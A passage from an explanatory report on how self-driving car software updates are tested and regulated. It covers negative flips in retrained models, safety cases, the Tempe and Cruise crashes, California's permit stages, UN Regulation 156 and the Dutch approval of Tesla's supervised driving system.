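An update made for one place can affect driving in others. According to Waymo's *safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025), when the company enters a new city, it compares its driving with a proven baseline, refines the software for local conditions if necessary, and delivers the changes in regular releases. If a network retrained for one city is also used in others, engineers have to test it on those cities' streets too.

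### Negative flips behind a better average

Negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, also occur in tests of the whole driving system. Suppose engineers run both releases through the same 10,000 scenarios, and the failures fall from 100 to 80:

| | Release B passes | Release B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Release A passes | 9,860 | 40 |
| Release A fails | 60 | 40 |

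Release B fixes 60 of the old failures and creates 40 new ones. The negative flip rate, which is the share of all cases that went from right to wrong, is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This rate is low because most scenarios are easy for both releases. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a study of language software, adds negative flip impact, which divides the number of negative flips by the new model's total errors. Here it is 40/80, so the update introduced half of release B's failures.

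The kind of failure matters as well as the number, as with the pedestrian pictures. If the 60 fixed failures were needless stops and the 40 new ones are failures to yield to pedestrians, release B is more dangerous despite its better score. If 30 of the 40 new failures happen in rain, the company may be able to find a common cause, or keep release B off the road when it rains.

If the update were as likely to fix a failure as to create one, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time. The evidence that release B would do better on other scenarios of the same kind is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Randomness in training can also cause flips. When Li, Mao and colleagues trained the same planner twice with different random seeds, the two versions disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. They recommend comparing the flips from an update with this background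 level.

Across the study's 12 PlanTF runs, later retraining steps turned 116 passes on earlier groups into failures and 117 failures into passes. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the pass rate hardly moved even though the planner's behaviour had changed in 233 cases.

### Training a network to keep its old successes

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues named negative flips and showed how persistent they are. Two image networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, each classified 78.3% of the test pictures correctly. They disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures. If the flips went equally in both directions, replacing one network with the other would change about 5.2% of the pictures from right to wrong without improving accuracy.

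Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new network to imitate the old one where the old one was right. For each training picture, the method adds a penalty for the distance between the two networks' outputs, with weight α if the old network was wrong and α + β if it was right. In a test with the same design and data, the method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's overall error rate barely changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

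Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced the rate further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million weights instead of 12 million. A car's computer has to finish its calculations many times a second, so such a large increase would be hard to accommodate.

The gains are smaller when the new network also has to learn new categories. Ricci and colleagues found that focal distillation then reduced the flip rate on ImageNet from 9.15% to 7.55% at best, while their own method reduced it to 6.02%. Their method gives the new categories a head start during training, which forces the network to recognise the old ones by a wider margin. It removes the head start before the network is used.

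A developer could also keep the old model running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions this approach in its survey of earlier work. A car would then need enough computing power for both models and a reliable rule for choosing between them.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for ways to predict which cases would flip in six updates of language models. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the flips, and the best predictor depended on the task. If driving networks behave similarly, engineers cannot limit their search to cases where the old release had low confidence. All these methods for reducing flips were tested outside driving, mostly on photographs, so the results do not show how many driving failures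 a developer could prevent.

### One model for the whole driving task

In a modular system, engineers can look at the detector's list of objects and the planner's path to find out which part went wrong. An end-to-end system instead uses one model for the whole driving task. AV2.0, from the British company Wayve, for example, is a single neural network trained directly on data.

This makes several steps of the pipeline less informative. There are few separate functions to unit test, and engineers cannot test a planner alone by giving it the true positions of objects. Retraining may change perception, prediction and planning at once. Closed-loop simulation also has to supply realistic sensor data that change with every movement of the car, whereas a separate planner would need only a list of objects.

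Some developers train the network to produce an extra output that engineers can inspect, such as an overhead map of the surroundings. But the map can look fine even when the car drives badly. In the perception-update experiment by Li, Xiao and colleagues, the old and new models produced such maps almost equally well, but the driving score fell by nearly two-thirds.

Changing the car's sensors as well lowered the score to 15.31 out of 100. Adding a small conversion layer raised it to 91.19 after less than an hour of training, compared with 97.56 after 22 hours of retraining the rest of the driving software. The conversion layer leaves the old planner's weights unchanged, but a car that scores 91 instead of 98 still drives differently, so the old test results no longer apply to it. A single model that the developer always retrains as a whole would avoid this mismatch between old and new parts,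 but each update would change everything at once.

Japan raised the problem at the UN in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its paper credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and costing less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. The paper also raises concerns that it is hard to see how the model reaches its decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. All three problems also affect updates. For example, an engineer who cannot reproduce a failure cannot be sure that the next release has fixed it.

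Japan asks the working group to identify the issues, discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments. It does not yet propose a rule.

### Repairing the safety case

Test results in a safety case apply to a particular version of the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues, for robots in general, that engineers cannot presume the old evidence still holds after a material change. The safety claim may still be true, but the company has to support it again.

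Suppose engineers claim in the safety case for release A that the taxis detect pedestrians early enough to stop, and cite the old detector's test report as evidence. Release B has a retrained detector, so the report no longer supports the claim. The engineers mark the claim as open, along with every broader claim that depends on it. They test the new detector and find that it misses 80 people the old one detected. They can close the claim if they show that the new detector finds those people a few frames later, with enough time to stop. If it does so only in daylight, they could restrict both the claim and the taxis to daylight. If they can't show either, they have to hold the release back.

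UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, connects claims to safety performance indicators. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim may no longer be true. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) build such indicators into a life cycle for the whole safety argument. A company begins with a general template, adapts it to a particular vehicle, and maintains the resulting argument after deployment. The researchers warn against collecting evidence first and writing the argument around it, a bias they link to severe incidents in aviation. An update creates the same temptation because the company already has an argument it would like to keep.

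An example is an automated truck that is not allowed to drive in heavy snow. One claim is that the truck recognises snowfall correctly, and the indicator is how often it fails to do so. If the failure rate crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold was wrong and adjust it. If detection is too poor, they may have to change the sensors or narrow the operating conditions, and then rewrite that part of the argument. The original template was also incomplete, because it had claims about detecting forbidden conditions but none that the truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre.

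This worked example is small and uses no data from a truck. Loba and colleagues leave a complete argument for a specific set of operating conditions to future work. So they have proposed a procedure for maintaining a safety case but have not yet shown that a company can keep up with it.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which has a co-author from Wayve, comes closer to a commercial system. It applies Assurance 2.0, a method that records the evidence for a claim alongside doubts about it, called defeaters. The framework divides the safety case by stage of development, then by factors such as people, tools and methods. For changes after deployment, it calls for an impact assessment, renewed testing and an updated safety case.

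The study shows that sample worksheets can be filled in for Wayve's AV2.0. It presents three of the 15, with no test results and no example of an actual update. Future work includes software to draw the full argument automatically and further ways to quantify confidence in the evidence. In the worksheet on changes after deployment, the evidence is documents describing the company's techniques, and the check is whether each has passed an audit. All of those documents could pass even if a retrained detector missed 80 people whom the previous version found.

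## Should vehicles that are still experimental be allowed on public roads?

Some faults appear only in traffic, even after thorough simulation, track tests and a safety case, so people on the road are the first to encounter them. Defenders of road testing often compare an experimental car to a student driver. In California, a teenager practises for at least 50 hours with an adult in the car, passes a test, and for the next year may not drive late at night or carry other young people unsupervised. Other road users accept beginners because people can learn to drive in traffic only on public roads.

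### How far the student-driver comparison holds

The comparison with learner drivers is a good argument for starting experimental vehicles under supervision and in easy conditions. Software has one advantage over new drivers, who repeat the same mistakes every year. Once a developer corrects a fault in one car, it can correct it in every car.

Faults spread just as easily, though. Waymo's school-bus fault was in all 3,067 vehicles that the company recalled, whereas a student who misjudges a school bus endangers only the people around one car. A student also has sixteen years' experience of how people behave, so an examiner doesn't need to check whether they know that pedestrians sometimes cross the road away from a crossing. And as with Liu's proposed driver's test, the comparison stops holding after the first update, because the updated software can be, in effect, a different driver from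 the one that passed.

Supervision is the weakest part of the comparison. A driving instructor stays alert because the student makes a mistake every few minutes, while a test driver may watch software drive correctly for days. A crash usually requires the software to make a dangerous error and the test driver to miss it:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the test driver misses

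Testing can become more dangerous as the software improves, because the test driver may get bored and miss more of its errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early version makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and an alert test driver misses one error in 1,000. The car crashes once in a million miles, about half as often as American drivers report crashes. A later version makes one error every 100,000 miles, but the test driver is now bored and misses one in five. The car then crashes once in 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

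### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, but the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A car travelling at about 40 mph needs two to three seconds of hard braking to stop, so the test car could have stopped in time if it had braked hard when it first detected her, but not by the time it recognised the emergency.

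Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. That left the test driver as the main protection, and she was watching a video on her phone. Long hours cannot explain her inattention, because she had been driving for only about 19 minutes.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the test driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and lack of measures against their complacency. It criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

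Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, Uber could probably have found the fault without endangering anyone, by pulling a dummy and a bicycle across a closed track at night.

### The case for testing on public roads

Test tracks and simulators include only situations that engineers thought of, and a company that waited until it had found every rare event would never finish. Running new software silently, without letting it control the car, can record some of these events but cannot show how other people react to its driving. Driverless cars therefore cannot be developed without some testing in traffic. This reasoning justifies road tests only for events that engineers could not foresee or stage, so before testing on public streets, a company should know whether its software can handle someone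 crossing outside a crosswalk.

A second argument is that delaying automated cars until they are much safer leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios, which varied when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The insurance magazine Canadian Underwriter summarised the gain from the early policy as thousands of lives saved over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

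A much simpler model shows where savings on that scale come from. Each year,

lives saved = deaths with human drivers × share of miles that automated cars drive × reduction in the death rate

Suppose human drivers cause 36,000 deaths a year. Automated cars take over another 2% of all miles each year after their introduction, and their advantage grows by five percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. Under the early policy they start now, at 10% safer. Under the waiting policies they start at 75% safer, after a delay:

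| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Start now | 272,000 |
| Wait 3 years | 245,000 |
| Wait 15 years | 77,000 |

The initial 10% safety advantage saves only 72 lives in the first year. Nearly all the benefit comes from starting adoption and improvement sooner. Even if the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, the early policy would still save far more lives overall, provided the cars soon improved. This makes the argument robust, but it also means that the policy would be justified under the model despite 72 additional deaths in the first year.

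The result depends mainly on the length of the delay. RAND's researchers expect cars to improve faster once they are in use. If developers could learn almost as much from simulation and a small supervised fleet, waiting might take three years instead of fifteen, and most of the difference in lives saved would disappear. A public backlash could also reverse the result, though in this example early crashes would have to slow adoption by more than 70% for a 15-year wait to save more lives.

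Neither model does much to justify testing an unproven car on public roads. *The Enemy of Good* concerns cars that already drive better than people, and an experimental car may drive worse. Regulators also could not check whether a car met the 10% threshold. Kalra and Paddock had earlier estimated that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20% lower death rate. Demonstrating a 10% difference would take over four times as many.

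### Consent, unequal risk and customers as testers

The Center for Auto Safety has been the most persistent opponent of public testing. In 2017 it called for a ban on testing on public roads and for mandatory safety reports. On 19 October 2018, seven months after Herzberg's death, it petitioned NHTSA to require companies testing on public roads to submit information about the safety of their systems. That December the Center for Auto Safety (2018) told the Department of Transportation that the department's voluntary guidance "places users of American roads at the mercy of unproven technology".

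The petition asked for much less than a ban. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made a similar recommendation that anyone testing a developmental system on public roads be required to submit a safety self-assessment, which NHTSA (2020) repeated in its reply. These assessments were still voluntary in May 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and companies have tended to file high-level descriptions that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

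Road tests can be criticized as experiments on people who have not agreed to them. One reply is that nobody agrees to share the road with student drivers either. Elected governments decide which risks traffic may impose, and a company could not ask every pedestrian. This is true, but medical research has faced the same difficulty. American researchers who study emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent must consult the community, publish their plans and obtain independent approval. Companies could meet similar conditions for road tests without asking every pedestrian.

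California requires companies to give local authorities written notice of the roads, dates and hours of driverless tests and the number of vehicles, but companies don't need the authorities' agreement. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recorded a complaint from the AAA motoring clubs in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for an earlier set of rules. The clubs said it was unclear what data or criteria the DMV used to grant permission.

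The risk is also unequal because companies concentrate their tests in a few cities. A cyclist in San Francisco may pass experimental cars every day, while most future customers never encounter one. Supporters can reply that those cities also get the service first, but that does little for someone who never rides in the taxis. Koopman and Widen's condition that automated driving should not shift risk onto vulnerable road users is therefore especially relevant during testing.

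Owners who volunteer to test unfinished software also expose road users who have not volunteered, such as the drivers behind the cars that received Tesla's faulty 10.3 release in 2021. In California, a test driver for an automated system needs training and a clean record, but an owner supervising driver assistance needs only an ordinary licence, because the testing rules cover Levels 3 to 5. Companies argue that the owner remains responsible and can take over. The Tempe crash is evidence against relying on that, since a test driver whose only job was to watch the road failed to do it. However, California's definition of an autonomous vehicle includes cars "designed with the goal" of reaching those levels, which may allow the DMV to treat some customer trials as tests.

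Industry's most common objection to stricter rules is that they would slow innovation. The Center for Auto Safety argues the reverse, because designers can add redundant parts and fail-safe software cheaply at the start, whereas late rules force expensive changes. This argument is convincing for features such as backup brakes, but less so for a pass mark in driving performance, which nobody yet knows how to set.

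### The Cruise crash and the suspended permits

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had passed through California's testing stages when one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Almost any student driver would have known to stay stopped, but the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet.

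On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The agency judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by not disclosing the dragging when it first met officials. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

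The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a driver, so in effect it returned a deployed fleet to test status. That November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update how the software responds after a collision. The fault took weeks to fix, but the company's concealment did lasting damage to its case for a new permit. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

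Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would almost certainly have missed a fault that rare. A track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed it only if someone had anticipated the situation.

### California's three stages

California opened a major revision of its rules on 25 April 2025, changed the text twice after public comment, and adopted it on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a compulsory sequence from supervised testing to commercial service. For cars of ordinary weight it works like this:

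| Stage | Who supervises | What the company must do first | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | Test in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | Public may ride free |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff, with nobody at the wheel | Drive 50,000 miles with a test driver | Public may ride free |
| Driverless deployment | Remote staff | Drive another 50,000 miles without a driver | Commercial service |

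Companies must test heavy lorries for 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and may drive some of those miles in other states. Taxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and a car without a steering wheel may need a federal exemption from standards written for human drivers.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the testing stages sets conditions for test drivers. They must have held a licence for three years, with no at-fault injury crash in that time, and have had no drink-driving conviction for ten years. They must also complete training in defensive driving and the limits of the system, which the company must match to the driver's experience and how mature the software is. These requirements address part of what went wrong in Tempe. But the provisions on test drivers do not require a second person or a camera that detects inattention, both of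 which the Department of Transportation had suggested by 2018 as ways to build public trust.

Meeting the 100,000-mile requirement would be weak statistical evidence of safety, even though it involves far more driving than the 1,250 miles a teenager covers in 50 hours of practice at 25 mph. If a car drove all 100,000 miles without a crash, that would establish with 95% confidence only that its crash rate was below 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the rate that American drivers report. The company can also spread those miles over several releases. The requirement can expose common faults and give the staff practice, but it cannot establish that the final version is safer than a human driver.

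Much therefore depends on the safety case, which every applicant must now describe to the DMV. The department may consult outside experts, and it approves deployment only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Covington. On other points the DMV relies on the company's own certification. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected that companies merely certify that they will answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and asked the state to collect data on whether they do.

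California's DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which counted every time a test driver took over. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules explains that these reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. Companies instead report hard braking, driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need rescue, and takeovers made in response to a system failure. This removes a misleading statistic, but companies now have to decide which takeovers count as responses to a failure.

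### Which changes need an amended permit

A deployment permit has no expiry date. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment lists seven changes for which a company needs an amended one: a different automation level, a new type of road, an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph, a new area, the removal of a restriction such as one on bad weather, a new vehicle model, and different days or hours. Before any of these, the operator of an ordinary driverless car must drive 25,000 more test miles, update the description of its safety case and pay $3,275. A new software release is not on the list:

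| Change to a driverless taxi service | Amended permit? |
|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian detector | No |
| New planning software for the same streets and hours | No |
| Top speed of 55 mph instead of 45 | No |
| Top speed of 65 mph instead of 45 | Yes |
| Service until 2 a.m. instead of midnight | Yes |
| Service in heavy rain, which the permit excluded | Yes |
| Service in another city | Yes |

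The company in the earlier example could therefore install release B in all 500 taxis overnight without applying, but would need 25,000 test miles to keep them running for two more hours. Changes in operating conditions are a poor proxy for changes in behaviour, although the list is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a taxi is driving after midnight.

Industry thought even this list was too broad. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, warned that the wording on which changes required an update could become "incredibly onerous", and questioned how the DMV would process all the updates. The driving is a small burden for a large company, since 20 test cars each covering 1,000 miles a week would finish it in about nine days. The paperwork may take longer, because the DMV has 30 business days to check that an application is complete and another 30 to request corrections. For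 driverless cars, it must also give 30 days' public notice.

The California DMV asks for the software version on applications for testing permits. According to its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, this lets it track risks by version. The DMV also expects companies to refine the safety case throughout the system's life. But the rules require a revised description only with a permit application, so a company must file one to get longer hours but not to replace its detector.

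California makes some updates compulsory for privately owned cars. The Center for Auto Safety (2017) objected to a proposal to make owners responsible for running the latest version, because many owners lack the technical skills. The current rules make the manufacturer responsible instead. It must keep the automated system switched off until the car has the available map updates and any updates needed for safety or new traffic laws. The manufacturer must have "fully validated" these updates, but nobody outside the company has to check that it did.

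The DMV can still act after a bad release. It can immediately suspend a permit if a company misrepresents safety information or deploys functions it did not disclose. It can also suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's flood recall was still open in May 2026, when the company had no permanent remedy. Short of suspension, the DMV can reduce the fleet, restrict the areas, weather or hours in which the vehicles may drive, or order a test driver back into the car.

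The rules may not last in this form. In May 2026, Covington reported that the California Teamsters, a union, had vowed legal action and that leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn or counteract the rules.

### A stricter state and a looser one

New York was stricter than California in 2025. It allowed automated cars on public roads only for tests and demonstrations, with a licensed person at the wheel, so no update could put unproven software in sole control. But the rule also prevented companies from offering a driverless service there, however good their record elsewhere, and it depended entirely on the kind of human supervision that failed in Tempe.

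Arizona relies largely on declarations by companies. Before operating without a human driver, a company gives the state a plan for dealing with police and emergency services, and a written statement that the vehicle complies with traffic and federal safety law and can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. Unlike California, Arizona does not require supervised miles or a safety case. This approach has helped make the Phoenix area one of the main places for driverless service, but it leaves the state with little evidence to examine before something goes wrong.

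California and Arizona treat updates to driverless taxis more similarly than their reputations suggest. Both let the company install a retrained detector without new permission, as long as the service stays the same. California's advantage is that its regulators know more about the company beforehand and can take a wider range of measures afterwards. Chinese cities also use staged test permits, but they control more directly which companies may move to the next stage.

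### Should a major update send a car back to test status?

If release B behaves very differently from release A, it should go back to supervised testing and have to qualify for its own permit, because the existing permit was granted for release A. Cruise's suspension shows that a regulator can return a company to supervised testing without banning it from the road.

A supervised period would catch frequent faults much better than rare ones. If 20 taxis drive release B for a combined 25,000 miles with test drivers aboard, an error that occurs every 1,000 miles should appear about 25 times. Waymo's school-bus fault was far rarer, and most of the fleet drove for about a week before it appeared. If each car drives the same distance, 20 cars would need almost three years to cover what 3,067 cars cover in a week. Engineers would have used their time much better by staging encounters with a stopped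 school bus, which would not have required a test driver in traffic.

Supervised driving is therefore most useful after changes so extensive that common faults are plausible, such as new sensors or a new end-to-end driving model. A rule would have to define these changes so that developers could not easily evade it. One option is to have the developer run the old and new releases through a large set of scenarios, some of them unknown to it in advance, and count how often the results differ. If they differed much more often than those of two training runs of the same model normally do, the new release would need test drivers. This measure would still miss a dangerous change confined to one situation, so the developer would also have to test the situations that its change-impact analysis identified.

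Treating updated taxis fully as test vehicles would be unnecessarily harsh. California forbids fares in test vehicles, so a company would lose its income from every affected taxi and have a strong reason to call each update minor. An urgent safety fix could also be delayed while the company found enough drivers. It would be better to use the DMV's power to require a test driver under an existing deployment permit, because the permit stays in force. The department currently uses this power to deal with problems that have already arisen, but it could also routinely require test drivers in the first 20 cars to receive a major update. The other 480 taxis would keep carrying passengers on release A, unless the update fixed a fault too dangerous to leave in them.

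## What do UN and EU approval rules require when the software changes?

European authorities approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell it. A software update can therefore change a car so that its approval no longer covers it, even if the car still drives on the same streets at the same hours. Under the UN regulations that Europe applies, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether an update has done this.

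Which rules apply depends on what the system does:

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | How manufacturers manage software updates, at any level of automation | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | In force since 2024 |
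| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in the EU | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems, as a basis for national law | Adopted in June 2026 |

### Regulation 156, step by step

Regulation 156 first requires a manufacturer to set up a software update management system, which covers how it prepares, checks, records and sends updates. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority, the RDW, audits this system or designates a technical service to do so, as RDW's *Software updates* explains. If the company passes, the RDW issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, though it can change or withdraw the certificate early. The manufacturer can apply for type approval of the vehicle only after RDW experts have then validated its tests or carried out their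 own. A company that updates its software every six weeks would send out 26 releases while a three-year certificate is valid.

For each regulation that the software helps the car meet, the manufacturer also defines an RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the regulation's number. A car with automated lane keeping, for example, has an R157SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a list of the software versions it covers, with check values for detecting altered files. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic socket. If the manufacturer does not store the number in the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority.

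For each update, the manufacturer then goes through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the cars that will receive the update and confirms that the new software is compatible with their hardware and existing software.
2. It traces which other systems depend on the software it is changing.
3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system. It has to consider whether an entry in the approval documents is now wrong, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether the update adds, alters or switches on a function.
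4. It records its answers, the purpose of the update, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.
5. If the update affects an approval, it goes to the authority before sending the software out.
6. It sends the update in a form protected against tampering and tells the owner what will change. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

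The third step determines how much outside scrutiny the update gets. If the manufacturer concludes that no approved system is affected, it files the record and sends the update without seeking approval. Otherwise, the approval authority can extend the existing approval after any further tests it considers necessary. If only the paperwork has changed, the authority can record a revision without tests. A car that no longer belongs to the approved type needs a new approval.

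The identification number changes only if the update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars with the same number therefore come under the same approval but may run different software releases. If the manufacturer retrained a detector and judged the change irrelevant to the approval, the number would stay the same.

### Two easy updates and a hard one

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with automated lane keeping, approved for speeds up to 60 km/h. It plans a minor update that corrects misspelt street names on the navigation screen, and a major one that raises the top speed of lane keeping to 95 km/h. It has also retrained the network that detects pedestrians and other obstacles:

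| | Street names | Higher top speed | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it affect an approved system? | No | Yes, lane keeping | Yes, though no listed function changes |
| Are the approval documents still correct? | Yes | No, they state 60 km/h | Probably |
| Do the old test results still cover the car? | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| What follows? | No action by the authority | Extension or new approval | Depends on the manufacturer's answers |
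| Identification number | Unchanged | New R157SWIN | New only if the approval changes |

The higher top speed is easy to classify as a major change. At 95 km/h the car has two and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, so it needs to detect obstacles further ahead, and braking tests at 60 km/h clearly no longer cover it. The first version of Regulation 157 allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h and a later one allows up to 130 km/h, so the authority would also have to check the car against the newer text.

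A retrained detector has the same speed range, sensors and list of functions as before. On a strict reading of the rules, tests of the old network don't apply to the new one, so every retraining would need an extension of the approval. On a lenient reading, a network that passes the manufacturer's own tests still does what the approval documents describe, so no retraining would need an extension. Regulation 156 sets no threshold between these readings, such as a number of changed test results. The manufacturer therefore chooses between them, and the strict reading takes more time and money.

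The manufacturer has to keep a record of that choice and show it to the authority on request. If the authority found a series of doubtful answers, it could withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and without one the manufacturer could not get new vehicle types approved. But this check usually comes later, perhaps at the next audit or after a crash. It also works better against dishonest answers than mistaken ones. For example, engineers who had missed the connection behind Waymo's school-bus fault could have recorded in good faith that the update affected nothing else.

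There is also a dispute over which authority should hold the records. A proposal before the UN working party on automated vehicles in 2026 would have a single authority issue both a company's management certificates and its vehicle approvals. Three industry associations objected that this would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They want authorities to be able to use each other's certificates by agreement. That would save work, but when a doubtful update arrived, the authority responsible for the car might never have looked closely at how the company classifies updates.

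### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the most prominent recent test of these rules. It is a driver assistance system, not an automated driving system, so it falls under UN Regulation 171, which sets minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance.

The system also does things that Regulation 171 does not yet permit. Article 39 of the EU's general regulation on type approval allows exceptions for such cases. The manufacturer has to show that its new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country can then grant provisional approval for its own territory. Other countries may recognise that approval, and the member states vote on whether to extend it to the whole EU. Ford used this route for its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise.

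The RDW approved Tesla's system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026, after examining it for more than a year and a half on its test track and public roads. Sensors must monitor the driver's eyes and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, but drivers don't have to keep their hands on it. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses use of the system.

RDW gave more detail after questions in the Dutch parliament that June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 RDW test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW's experts compared data from these test vehicles with data from recent Teslas without the system, and checked Tesla's statistics and how the company had collected the data.

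Repeating such an assessment for every release would be impractical. One crew working 40 hours a week would need 75 weeks to complete 3,000 hours of testing. If Tesla released a new version every six weeks, it would release a dozen more before the crew finished testing the first.

The road data also cover too little distance to show much about crashes. American drivers would report about two crashes in 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles). Any statistical evidence for the system must therefore have come mainly from events less serious than crashes. If trained testers drove the cars with the system and ordinary owners drove the others, part of any difference would also come from the drivers.

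According to the RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by June "without any relevant incidents". At American rates, human drivers would cause 0.16 deaths and 11 reported injuries over that distance. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence of safety. The absence of injuries would be some evidence if the RDW counts every injury as a relevant incident, but it does not specify this. Dutch roads are also safer than American ones, and a human supervised each car, so the record reflects the performance of the driver and the software together.

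### What happened when Tesla changed the software

After approval, the RDW follows the system through advance checks on updates and reports from Tesla. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who runs type approvals at the authority, said Tesla must check any significant software update with it in advance, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). The conditions also require Tesla to report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to the trade news site Electrek (2026). The RDW has since raised the frequency to once a month for the time being.

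RDW put a set of changes through the first check in the autumn and approved them. They included a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which must appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. Afonso (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, that Tesla had also reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the car's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

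Prior approval worked as intended here, and the update was also unusually easy to judge. An assessor can read the new margin in the documents and confirm it in an afternoon's driving. The change also makes the car slower, which seldom makes it more dangerous, although a car doing 55 km/h in 65 km/h traffic will be overtaken more often. A retrained perception network has no such number to check. How the RDW treats an update to one depends on what it considers significant. Outsiders can see little of that decision, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval and the authority cannot always disclose the details.

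The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not comparable. A fault reported in the United States may therefore not exist in Europe, and Tesla cannot cite the billions of miles its American customers have driven as direct evidence that the European version is safe.

### The objections of the European Transport Safety Council

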